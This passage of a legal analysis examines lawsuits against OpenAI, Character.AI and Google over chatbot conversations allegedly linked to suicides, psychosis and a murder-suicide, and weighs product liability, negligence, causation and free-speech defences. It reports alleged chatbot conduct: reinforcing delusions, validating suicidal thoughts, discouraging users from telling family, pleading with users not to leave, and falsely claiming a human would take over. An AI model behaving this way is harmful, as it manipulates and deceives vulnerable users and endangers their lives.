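Better evidence may emerge during the wait than emerged in Garcia's case. By the petition's estimate, the lawyers will need to question at least 20 OpenAI employees and collect terabytes of records, which could include the reward signals the company used and what its staff knew about them. Any appeal would go to California's First Appellate District, whose published decisions bind trial courts across the state. But a decision there could settle only the legal issues the cases share, not what caused each person's harm.

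### One murder-suicide, two lawsuits

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in the Connecticut home they shared. Both estates blame ChatGPT. They say that over hundreds of hours it confirmed his belief that people close to him, including his mother, were spying on him and trying to kill him.

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court that December, and its suit is now part of JCCP 5431. The suit also names Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, as a defendant, according to Fortune (2025). Later that month, Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI separately in federal court in San Francisco. The two suits make the same claims: strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design and warnings, unfair competition, wrongful death, and a survival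 action, which lets an estate pursue claims the dead person could have brought.

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because the state case covered the same events. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that finding GPT-4o had encouraged delusions that led to an attack on someone else would not settle whether it had encouraged self-harm. He also reasoned that the duty to warn depends on which risks OpenAI knew or should have known about, and OpenAI may have known of one risk but not the other.

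The ruling decided which court may hear the case and did not address the merits of the claims, but it could matter for the other plaintiffs. When a state's highest court has not settled a question of state law, a federal judge hearing a claim under that law has to predict how it would rule. Seeborg may therefore have to decide how California law applies to chatbots before any California appeals court does, and OpenAI must defend itself in two courts that could disagree.

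*Lyons* also raises a problem absent from the suicide cases. Adams never chose to use ChatGPT and could not have logged off, so arguments about the user's own responsibility are weak against her estate but stronger against Soelberg's. His lawyers must persuade a jury that ChatGPT also harmed a man who killed his mother. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports from the complaint that he had struggled with alcohol abuse after a divorce.

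### The newest suits

The suits filed in 2026 cover a much wider range of harm. One filed in June, which closely resembles the long-conversation case, alleges that GPT-4o discouraged a 24-year-old woman from seeking help before her suicide (Daily Journal, *OpenAI sued over chatbot's alleged role in young woman's suicide*, 2026). A man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt says that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

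The total number of suits is a poor guide to how many people blame emotional manipulation, because other suits have little to do with attachment. The parents of a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose say in a May suit that ChatGPT acted as his "drug coach", according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a complaint about medical advice. In April, families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven federal suits alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter after her account had been flagged, according to Michigan Public (2026).

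One plaintiff has already obtained a temporary court order. She alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order applied only to his account and did not require OpenAI to change the model.

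On 13 and 14 October, private plaintiffs filed five more suits against OpenAI, in the same week that the eight states filed theirs. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) list four filed in San Francisco by or on behalf of James Gates, Garrett Works, Mariah Hill and Mathias Habib in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The fifth is a proposed federal class action over children's data.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, steered him unprompted towards dark ideas and romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers. When he began to express suicidal thoughts in late March, it allegedly neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organisations representing the family, says he had no history of mental health problems. If the evidence supports that, OpenAI will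 find it harder to argue, as it did against the Raines, that the causes of their son's death lay earlier in his life.

The Habib case could also show whether the problem ended with GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew that model from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the conversations in March and April must have involved a newer one. A finding against the newer model would undermine any argument that the danger was limited to one retired product. It would also require different evidence, because documents about GPT-4o's 2024 launch would prove little about later models.

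Hill and Works, both adults, say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused psychosis from which they are now recovering. Their lawyers say Hill longed to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works wanted a reliable source of information. "AI psychosis" is not an official diagnosis, and Calvert notes that making it one could strengthen such claims. For now, doctors will have to testify about each plaintiff's illness without an agreed account of how a chatbot might cause it.

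Google also faces a suit over its own chatbot, Gemini. A North Carolina couple allege that their 13-year-old daughter used it on a school-issued laptop, and that it led her into a "life-threatening obsession" and coached her in planning suicide. The case is now in federal court in California, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Families have much less say over the software on a school laptop than over whether to subscribe to a companion app. Google may answer that the school shares responsibility for what pupils could open on its laptops.

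Several plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT worked to keep its users talking, but they make this claim to explain a death or a breakdown. None of these suits is about a goodbye message alone.

| Case | Alleged conduct | Main legal claims | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Companion chatbots formed a sexualised relationship with a 14-year-old who died by suicide | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive practices | Most claims survived in May 2025; news of a settlement in January 2026 |
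| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT validated a 16-year-old's suicidal thoughts and displaced his family | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unfair competition | In JCCP 5431; OpenAI denies liability; no trial date |
| *Shamblin*, *Lacey*, *Enneking* and *Fox* (for Joe Ceccanti) | ChatGPT fostered dependence and encouraged suicide | As in *Raine*, plus negligence per se | In JCCP 5431; no trial date |
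| *Madden*, *Brooks* and *Irwin* | ChatGPT reinforced delusions | Product liability, negligence, unfair competition | In JCCP 5431; no trial date |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT fed the paranoia of a man who killed his mother | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unfair competition | In JCCP 5431; no trial date |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | The same conversations led to the man's own suicide | As in *First County Bank* | In federal court; judge refused to pause it in April 2026 |
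| *Habib v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT drew a 15-year-old into dark philosophy before his suicide | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Filed in October 2026; part of the coordinated group |
| *Hill* and *Works* | Months of manipulation led to psychosis | Product liability, negligence | Filed in October 2026; lawyers expect them to join JCCP 5431 |
| North Carolina couple's suit against Google | Gemini on a school laptop led a 13-year-old into an obsession and coached her in planning suicide | Product liability, negligence | In federal court in California |

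## Product liability for a chatbot's design and warnings

To win on strict product liability, a plaintiff must show that the chatbot is a product, that its design or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused a kind of harm the law compensates. In the goodbye case, the argument for a defect is surprisingly strong, but the claim fails because the subscriber has no injury to sue over. In the long-conversation case, the injury is clear, and the main difficulty is proving causation.

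### Whether a chatbot is a product

Judges developed strict liability for physical goods. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples. A later edition defines products as tangible but also includes things like electricity if people distribute and use them much like tangible goods. A chatbot arguably qualifies, because a company supplies one design to millions of strangers who can't inspect it. EU legislation explicitly counts software as a product.

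OpenAI rejects the label. In October 2026 it argued in a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. (The suits in question concern a mass shooting at Florida State University.)

Companies usually say that a chatbot is either a service or a form of expression. The service argument is weaker. Users do pay for access to software that runs on the company's computers, much as they might pay for a gym. But a service normally involves somebody doing work for a particular customer, and nobody at OpenAI does such work when a user talks to ChatGPT.

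The expression argument is more serious, because courts have long refused to treat words and ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court applying California law rejected the claims of two people who had fallen critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. A chatbot can be used like a chart, as when someone asks it for a safe dose of paracetamol, or more like a book or a friend, as when someone tells it about his despair.

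In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), Judge Anne Conway held that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. She drew on a Florida case about a Lyft driver whose app allegedly distracted him and caused a crash. The injured person in that case objected to how the app worked, not to any idea in it.

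Lawyers summarise the ruling differently. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the product question remains open, while Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* treats the decision as confirming that courts will judge AI systems by their design. Conway did answer the question, but her answer depends on whether the app can be separated from what its characters say.

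Anyone can describe most of the design faults Conway listed without knowing what a character said. The app did not confirm users' ages, and it gave them no way to report a problem or exclude indecent content. But she also listed characters' human mannerisms, which according to the complaint included stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm" and "Heh". Those mannerisms are output, so her list already includes a tendency to say certain things. Conway did not discuss the difficulty of separating that kind of design choice from what the characters say.

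The plea in the goodbye case raises the same problem. Unlike a novel, which has the same sentences for every buyer, a chatbot has a tendency to produce a sentence about being hurt when a user leaves. Testers can measure how often it does so, as De Freitas and colleagues did, which makes the tendency look like a property of the product. The objection is that the tendency is harmful only because of what the words mean. A newspaper's editorial line is also a tendency to print certain things, and nobody would call it a product defect.

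One way to apply Conway's line is to ask whether the company could fix the fault without restricting what the chatbot may express:

| Design choice | Could the company fix it without restricting what the chatbot says? | Likely side of the line |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | Yes | Design |
| Memory switched on by default | Yes | Design |
| A reward signal based on minutes in the app | Yes, by choosing another signal | Probably design |
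| Pleading when a user says goodbye | Partly, for example by ending the chat automatically | Disputed |
| Validating a user's despair | No | Disputed, and closer to expression |

This gives plaintiffs a reason to challenge the reward signal and the memory feature rather than individual messages. That approach won't always work, because a judge may treat a claim about training as a claim about content if jurors can find the harm only by reading the messages.

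In California, where most of the ChatGPT suits are pending, the closest precedents conflict. In 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the Los Angeles social-media cases, dismissed the strict liability claims because she did not regard the platforms as products, but she kept the negligence claims. The same year, a federal judge in Oakland assessed the platforms feature by feature and found that some alleged defects sufficiently resembled defects in physical goods. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* urges California to extend product liability to platform features. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman warned that early wins like Garcia's could prove to be false hope for plaintiffs.

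If the plaintiffs lose on this point, they can still claim negligence, so it matters less than the attention it gets suggests. Negligence requires a duty of care. Conway found no authority for basing one on the company's control over its own app, since the Florida cases on preventing suicide involve physical custody, as in a hospital. She did accept a duty based on the company's having created a foreseeable risk that it could control. California precedent is less helpful to the plaintiffs. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's supreme court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to prevent his death. OpenAI could argue that it owes its users no greater duty than a pastor owes the people he counsels. The plaintiffs' best reply is that they accuse ChatGPT of making things worse, whereas the pastors were accused of doing too little.

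Companion apps often run on another company's model, so a court may also have to decide whether the model's developer is liable for a defective part. In Florida, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into a product that became defective as a result. Conway let the claim against Google proceed because Garcia alleged that the company had contributed technology and computing infrastructure tailored to Character Technologies' needs. Supplying similar technology available to anyone would not have been enough. A developer that sells the same model to every start-up therefore faces less risk of liability, unless the model's training already makes it plead with users.

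### Two tests for a defective design

Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff in California can prove a design defect in either of two ways. One is the consumer-expectations test, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* notes that the Raines rely on this test. It suits the long-conversation case well, because hardly anyone who signs up for help with spreadsheets expects the software to talk them out of confiding in their family.

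The California Supreme Court has limited the consumer expectations test to cases where jurors can judge safety from everyday experience. OpenAI will presumably argue that nobody has everyday experience of training a language model. But jurors don't need to understand the training to judge the conversation, just as they don't need to understand combustion to know that a parked car should not explode. A harder problem is that expectations change. The more people read about flattering chatbots, the less an ordinary consumer can claim to be surprised by one, and a subscriber who chose a jealous girlfriend character may well expect it to plead with them.

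Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, judged largely by whether a safer design was feasible at acceptable cost. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for this kind of reasoning in 1947, in a negligence case about a runaway barge. Adapted to a product with many users, it says that a company should take a precaution if:

B < (p₀ − p₁) × N × L

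Here B is the yearly burden of the precaution, including any loss of usefulness, N is the number of users, and L is the loss per harmed user. A user's yearly chance of harm is p₀ under the present design and p₁ with the precaution.

Suppose a chatbot has 20 million users, and 10 of them a year seriously harm themselves after long conversations about despair. The company could add software that flags such conversations and staff who review them, and only 6 people a year would then harm themselves. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The reviewers cost $30 million. The software also wrongly interrupts 200,000 people, and if each interruption costs the user $20 in annoyance, that adds $4 million. Valuing each serious injury at $10 million gives:

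B = $30 million + $4 million = $34 million

(p₀ − p₁) × N × L = (0.0000005 − 0.0000003) × 20,000,000 × $10 million = $40 million

The precaution is worth taking, so the design without it is defective. But if the precaution prevented three injuries a year instead of four, its benefit would fall to $30 million and the same design would not be defective. A difference of one injury a year among 20 million users decides the result, and no company or expert can estimate the effect of a design change that precisely. Real juries weigh the same considerations more loosely, without doing this calculation.

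Because the evidence is so uncertain, it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. In California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. A plaintiff could therefore win against OpenAI in San Francisco with evidence that would be too weak in those states. This shift in the burden of proof is the main advantage the California plaintiffs would lose if the court decided that ChatGPT is not a product.

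The goodbye case is easier under this test. Users would lose almost nothing if the company removed the plea, and the company could hardly count the revenue it earns by delaying their exit as a benefit to them. The burden of removing the plea is therefore roughly zero, and even seven cents' worth of lost time per goodbye outweighs it.

### What could serve as a safer design

The easiest alternative design for a plaintiff to propose is often a feature around the model, because an expert can say exactly what it would do and cost. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT showed their son a message about handing him over to a human when no human was there. The company could have removed that message or actually connected users to a human. A feature that ends or pauses the conversation is nearly as easy to specify, but it could leave a desperate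 person alone.

Another company's product can also show what is feasible. Flourish, for example, does not use manipulative farewells. But it is a wellness companion, and the maker of a romantic companion would argue that it sells a different kind of product. Courts generally don't make the manufacturer of a convertible justify not building a saloon. This defence works better for a chatbot's affection than for its pleas to stay, because a devoted character can still let the user leave.

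Plaintiffs may also want to use the company's later versions as evidence. Federal courts generally bar them from using safety improvements made after an injury to prove a defect, because admitting that evidence might discourage companies from making improvements. California's equivalent rule does not apply to strict liability claims. The plaintiffs in JCCP 5431 may therefore be able to use OpenAI's later safeguards to prove a defect. Soelberg's estate, which is suing in federal court over the same kind of conversation, might be able to introduce them only for narrower purposes, such as showing that they were feasible if OpenAI disputes it.

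A retrained model is the hardest alternative design to prove. Changing a reward signal alters thousands of behaviours, and a model that flatters less may also comfort less, which matters because companions can reduce loneliness. In the simulations by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, some safety training made the manipulation subtler. Comparing the two models is at least easier than crash-testing cars, because an expert can send both models the same thousand messages in an afternoon and count the bad replies.

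### Whether a warning would have helped

A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a risk it knew or should have known about, even if the design was sound. For example, users would want to know that safeguards may weaken in long conversations, as OpenAI has said its own may. The company published that statement after Adam Raine's death, so his parents will need records showing that it knew of the risk earlier.

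The plaintiff must then show that a warning would have prevented the injury. Under Florida law, according to Conway's order, a plaintiff loses if she never read the product's warnings or already knew the risk. Garcia got past this stage by alleging that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. The company objected that she hadn't claimed any history of reading software warnings, but Conway knew of no rule requiring her to.

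Garcia's argument depends on someone other than the user receiving the warning. The man in the long-conversation case is an adult, so the warning would have to work on him. When he signs up for help with a spreadsheet, a notice about emotional dependence looks irrelevant. Four months later it is relevant, but by then he may trust the chatbot more than a pop-up warning, and he can ask the chatbot whether to take the warning seriously.

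The available evidence is discouraging, though none of it tests this kind of warning on someone in his position. In the farewell experiments, people kept chatting even though they knew Jessie was software, and Adam Raine's parents say his conversations continued despite the referrals that OpenAI cites in its defence. But a referral doesn't warn the user about the product. A warning such as "This chatbot tends to agree with you, and its safety features get less reliable the longer you talk" might work better, particularly if it came before the user became attached. Notifying a relative the user had chosen in advance might work even better.

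A few states presume that a user would have followed an adequate warning, but California generally does not. A warning also does not excuse a bad design. Under the usual rule, a company should remove a danger if it reasonably can, instead of warning people about it.

In some suits, "duty to warn" instead means a duty to alert other people to a dangerous user. OpenAI says it had no such duty before the Florida State shooting and could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Winning that argument would do little to defeat a claim that OpenAI should have warned the user himself.

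### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

Mondaq's defence-side article describes causation and proof as still central to these cases, which seems right. American courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act, so a careless defendant was not considered the legal cause of the death. They made exceptions, for example where the defendant had custody of the person or had caused a mental illness that left the person unable to control the impulse to commit suicide. The California decision in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960) goes further where the defendant meant to cause serious mental distress, requiring only that the conduct was a substantial factor in the suicide. The Raines' allegation of intentional misconduct could therefore help them on causation as well as on damages, although proving that OpenAI meant to distress anyone would be very hard.

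Foreseeability is the more promising argument. An intervening act does not usually excuse a defendant if the risk of that act is what made the conduct dangerous. A company that trains its chatbot to respond to suicidal users, and writes a protocol for them, can't easily claim that a user's suicide was unforeseeable.

Illness that began before the conversations does not defeat a claim either. A defendant must take the victim as it finds him, so it can be liable for making an existing depression worse, though only for the worsening. At trial, defendants will offer other explanations for the harm. Before the next round of social-media trials in California, the companies and the teenagers suing them argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

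Medical records may also be wrong about the cause of a user's problems. Sewell Setzer's therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, but did not know about Character.AI and attributed his problems to social media. A company could cite that diagnosis to a jury as evidence from a professional who had met him. His mother could answer that the therapist was right to suspect an app but did not know he was using Character.AI.

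The user's own choices usually reduce the damages without eliminating them. If a California jury put 40% of the blame on the man in the long-conversation case, he would recover 60% of his losses. In Florida, a plaintiff who bears more than half of the blame generally recovers nothing. The man's lawyers would argue that the chatbot was defective because it wore down his judgement, so the poor choices that followed shouldn't reduce what the company owes.

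The hardest thing to prove is that a safer chatbot would have prevented the injury. In the invented example, the precaution cut injuries from ten a year to six. Without further evidence, the chance that it would have prevented any particular one of the ten injuries is 4 in 10, but a civil plaintiff has to show that it more likely than not would have. All ten people could therefore sue and lose, even though the design was defective and the precaution would have spared four of them.

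Evidence from the individual case can strengthen the claim that a chatbot caused the harm. Chat logs record what the user said, what the chatbot replied and when, which is far more than anyone has about the effect of a television programme. Timing can also help, and Shamblin's parents point to a four-hour exchange immediately before his death. A jury would also have specific evidence to consider if a man wrote "I think I'll tell my brother tonight", read a reply discouraging it, and then didn't tell him.

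Experts could also feed his messages to a safer model and record its replies. This replay is realistic only up to the first reply that differs from the original, because the man would have written something else after that. Experts could use it to show that the safer model would have told him to call his brother, but not to show whether he would have done so.

### Which losses count

Death and physical injury clearly count as harm in product liability cases, but plaintiffs whose harm was only psychological have more difficulty. Courts worry that claims for distress would be endless and easy to exaggerate, so most limit them. Florida usually requires a physical impact or physical symptom, and California allows negligence claims for serious distress mainly where the defendant had a particular duty towards the plaintiff. People who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis are better placed than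 people who say it upset them, because they can point to a serious illness and perhaps a hospital stay or a lost job.

Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress could have covered purely emotional harm, but Conway dismissed it because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Her allegations included sexualised conversations with a 14-year-old. If those were not enough, a claim based on a companion chatbot saying it will be hurt would almost certainly fail.

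Product liability claims for purely financial losses fail for a different reason. Under the economic loss rule, a buyer who merely got poor value has to use contract or consumer law. The subscriber in the goodbye case could try to recover her monthly fee that way, but not through product liability, even though she would have a good chance of proving that her companion chatbot's clinginess was a defect.

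### The social-media verdicts of 2026

Trials over social media are the best guide to how a jury might decide a chatbot case. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) describes the case of K.G.M., a woman of 20 who said that she had been hooked on social media since childhood and that this had made her mental health worse. A Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her.

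New Mexico won a verdict that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law by misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young people (MediaPost, *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). In August a judge ruled that the company had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026). Later that month, a week into a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states for up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026).

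| Case | Legal theory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Negligence | March 2026 verdict of $3 million in damages, with a further $3 million recommended as punishment. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. |
| New Mexico against Meta | Consumer protection | March 2026 verdict of $375 million. In August a judge ordered $567 million for treatment and prevention programmes. |
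| 47 states against Meta | Addictive design hidden from the public, and collection of children's data | August 2026 settlement of up to $17.1 billion, with changes to the apps |

(A separate New Mexico case, over privacy and content moderation on Facebook, led to an order for $25 billion in October, according to Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). It has little bearing on addictive design.)

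K.G.M.'s victory is the most relevant to the chatbot suits, because her jury accepted that design can harm the mind of someone already struggling. The jury found negligence, so the verdict did not depend on whether Instagram or YouTube is a product. If the verdict survives the appeals, the ChatGPT plaintiffs will have a way to win without relying on Conway's distinction.

K.G.M.'s case applies less well to a chatbot's design. The plaintiff's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, partly to avoid arguing about what other people had posted. A chatbot has a few such features, including notifications and memory, but the flattery and discouragement in the long-conversation case are words. OpenAI's own model produced those words, though, so the company can't blame another user for them as easily as Meta can. Jurors may also be less sympathetic to an adult, since the social-media plaintiffs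 were mostly children or had started using the apps as children.

States seem to pose a larger financial threat than injured individuals do, at least for now. If each of the 33 ChatGPT suits pending at the start of December brought in $6 million, the total would be about $200 million. This estimate is crude because a death would normally justify a larger award than K.G.M.'s, and her verdict could influence thousands of similar suits against social media companies. Even the settlement with the states equals only about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue.

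Meta's promises to the states may be the most useful part of the settlement for a chatbot regulator. They include a hard daily time limit for children, enforced pauses, no push notifications during school hours, and stronger age checks, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A chatbot company could adopt all of these without changing its model. They would shorten a teenager's conversations with a flattering chatbot but would not make the chatbot less flattering.

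The Oakland trial also produced good evidence of an engagement motive. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed their wellbeing. The ChatGPT plaintiffs will want a similar witness and documents that support the testimony.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of express promises. Companies that deploy someone else's system could also be liable, for instance if they substantially modified it. A developer could not use its terms of service to escape liability.

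The bill would help most with harms that ordinary product law leaves out. Its definition of harm includes emotional distress and any distortion of a person's behaviour that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The second part comes closer to describing emotional manipulation than anything in existing product law, although one plea at bedtime probably isn't offensive enough. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that a defect caused their harm, so the man in the long-conversation case would face much the same trial as he does now.

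The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and there is no public sign that either chamber has voted on it.

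## The free-speech and Section 230 defences

Even if Congress declared chatbots to be products, as the AI LEAD Act would, companies could still argue that the First Amendment protects what their chatbots say. The amendment forbids the government to restrict freedom of speech. It also limits private injury suits, because a court that awards damages for words is using government power to punish them. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which the free-speech group filed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, notes that civil liability can threaten speech just as regulation can.

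Section 230 is a separate defence that protects online services from liability for what other people post. It is much weaker for chatbots, and no American court appears to have decided whether it applies to them.

### The argument for protecting chatbot output

The companies' best precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court reasoned that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books and films do, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. A companion chatbot also has a character and dialogue, and is more interactive than most games. California had relied on studies linking games to aggression, but the Court found they showed only correlation and small effects. The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues are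 stronger evidence of causation, but they too showed only a small effect, and no lasting harm.

Courts have also rejected a long line of suits blaming violence or suicide on entertainment. In 1979 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a claim that three television networks had addicted a boy to violence before he killed an elderly neighbour. Later suits failed after blaming *Dungeons & Dragons* for a suicide, *Mortal Kombat* for a stabbing, and films, games and websites for a school shooting. Some of these rulings relied more on ordinary injury law than on the Constitution. The most difficult ruling for the ChatGPT plaintiffs is *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), because it comes from a California appeals court. The court ruled on First Amendment grounds against the parents of a 19-year-old who shot himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne.

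The court in *McCollum* asked whether the songs amounted to incitement, meaning speech directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. Calvert, a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks the First Amendment protects chatbot output. He expects most injury claims to fail if courts agree, unless plaintiffs can meet the incitement test. The man in the long-conversation case almost certainly could not meet it, because months of sympathetic agreement are not directed at anything imminent and harming oneself is generally not a crime.

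Companies can also rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards. A developer makes similar choices when it trains a model to be warm or blunt, or to refuse certain topics. FIRE's case page for *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* compares AI to any other tool for making expression.

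The defence may not need a human speaker, because the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without having to ask the post office for it, regardless of the foreign senders' rights. On this view, a subscriber has a right to receive her companion's messages even if no person wrote them. The argument fits the woman in the goodbye case poorly, since she was trying to end the conversation, but an order against the plea would also affect subscribers who want a clingy companion.

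The legal scholar Eugene Volokh objects to treating emotional manipulation as a reason to deny protection, since "most great literature is designed to be emotionally manipulative". He points out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) that *Romeo and Juliet* romanticises teenage suicide, and that nobody would want a jury to decide whether Shakespeare had been unreasonable. This is a good objection to a general ban on manipulation. It is less convincing for long conversations, because a play's text is the same for every reader, while a chatbot composes its next reply after a suicidal user has told it about his despair.

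Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology worries about what governments could do if chatbot output had no free-speech protection. A state could, for example, require chatbots to recognise only two genders. The FTC's proposal on steering suggests this concern is realistic. However, the law can protect chatbots from political censorship without protecting their makers from every injury suit, just as newspapers can criticise the government freely and still lose a libel case.

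### The arguments against

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, told Bloomberg Government that generative AI is "purely a process of statistical correlation" and doesn't communicate anyone's thoughts. In her separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform uses a language model to decide which posts are hateful and remove them. The majority left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A chatbot trained to maximise time in the app looks more like such a feed than like a newspaper.

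The lack of a human author is a weaker argument than it first appears. A composer who picks notes by rolling dice has still composed something, and developers control their models far more closely than that by choosing the reward signals and writing rules about tone and forbidden subjects.

Arguing that a chatbot's output is the company's own speech can undermine the company's defence on intent. If the company describes the plea "I'll be hurt if you leave" as its own editorial choice, it strengthens its claim to be a speaker but makes intent easier to prove. If it says the plea was an unforeseen result of training, as OpenAI says of GPT-4o's sycophancy, it has a better answer on intent but a weaker claim to have expressed anything. Companies can avoid this problem by relying on users' right to receive speech, which is one reason that argument matters so much.

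The plaintiffs can also accept that the output is speech and argue that the law may still punish it. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, made this point to Bloomberg Government and noted that some states criminalise telling someone to commit suicide. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who at 17 had pressed her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself. It held that the First Amendment did not protect words that were part of the crime. But in 2014 Minnesota's supreme court struck down a ban on "advising" or "encouraging" suicide while upholding the ban on assisting it. The California law that several ChatGPT plaintiffs cite covers advising, encouraging and assisting, so OpenAI could ask a court to limit it to assisting.

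California's supreme court has also allowed an injury suit over words that fell well short of incitement. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him forced a driver off the road, killing him. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect the station from liability. *McCollum* distinguished *Weirum* because Osbourne's songs did not urge listeners to do a particular thing at a particular time. A chatbot that tells a suicidal man to keep his plans from his brother falls somewhere between the radio contest and the songs. It also addresses one person and has information about his condition, which makes the old cases about songs and games less persuasive than their number suggests.

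Plaintiffs often say they are suing over design, which is conduct, and not over speech. This argument works best for age checks and memory settings. The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes it harder for governments to extend the argument to the conversation itself. Colorado had defended its ban on conversion therapy for minors as a regulation of medical treatment. Eight of the nine justices held that, as applied to a counsellor who only talked to her clients, the law regulated speech and discriminated by viewpoint. A state that called a chatbot's consolation "conduct" would face much the same objection. But the Court has recognised malpractice suits as a traditional way of regulating professionals, even though malpractice can consist of bad advice. An injury suit by someone who can prove harm may therefore fare better than a law that forbids certain messages in advance.

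Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less constitutional protection than literature or political debate, and misleading commercial speech gets none. An advert that falsely promises "a companion with real feelings" would therefore be unprotected. A companion chatbot's plea of "please don't leave" is harder to classify. Selling a novel doesn't make it commercial speech, and the plea doesn't offer anything for sale. But if a customer says she wants to cancel and the chatbot begs her to keep the subscription, a court could reasonably treat the message as a sales pitch.

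### What Judge Conway decided

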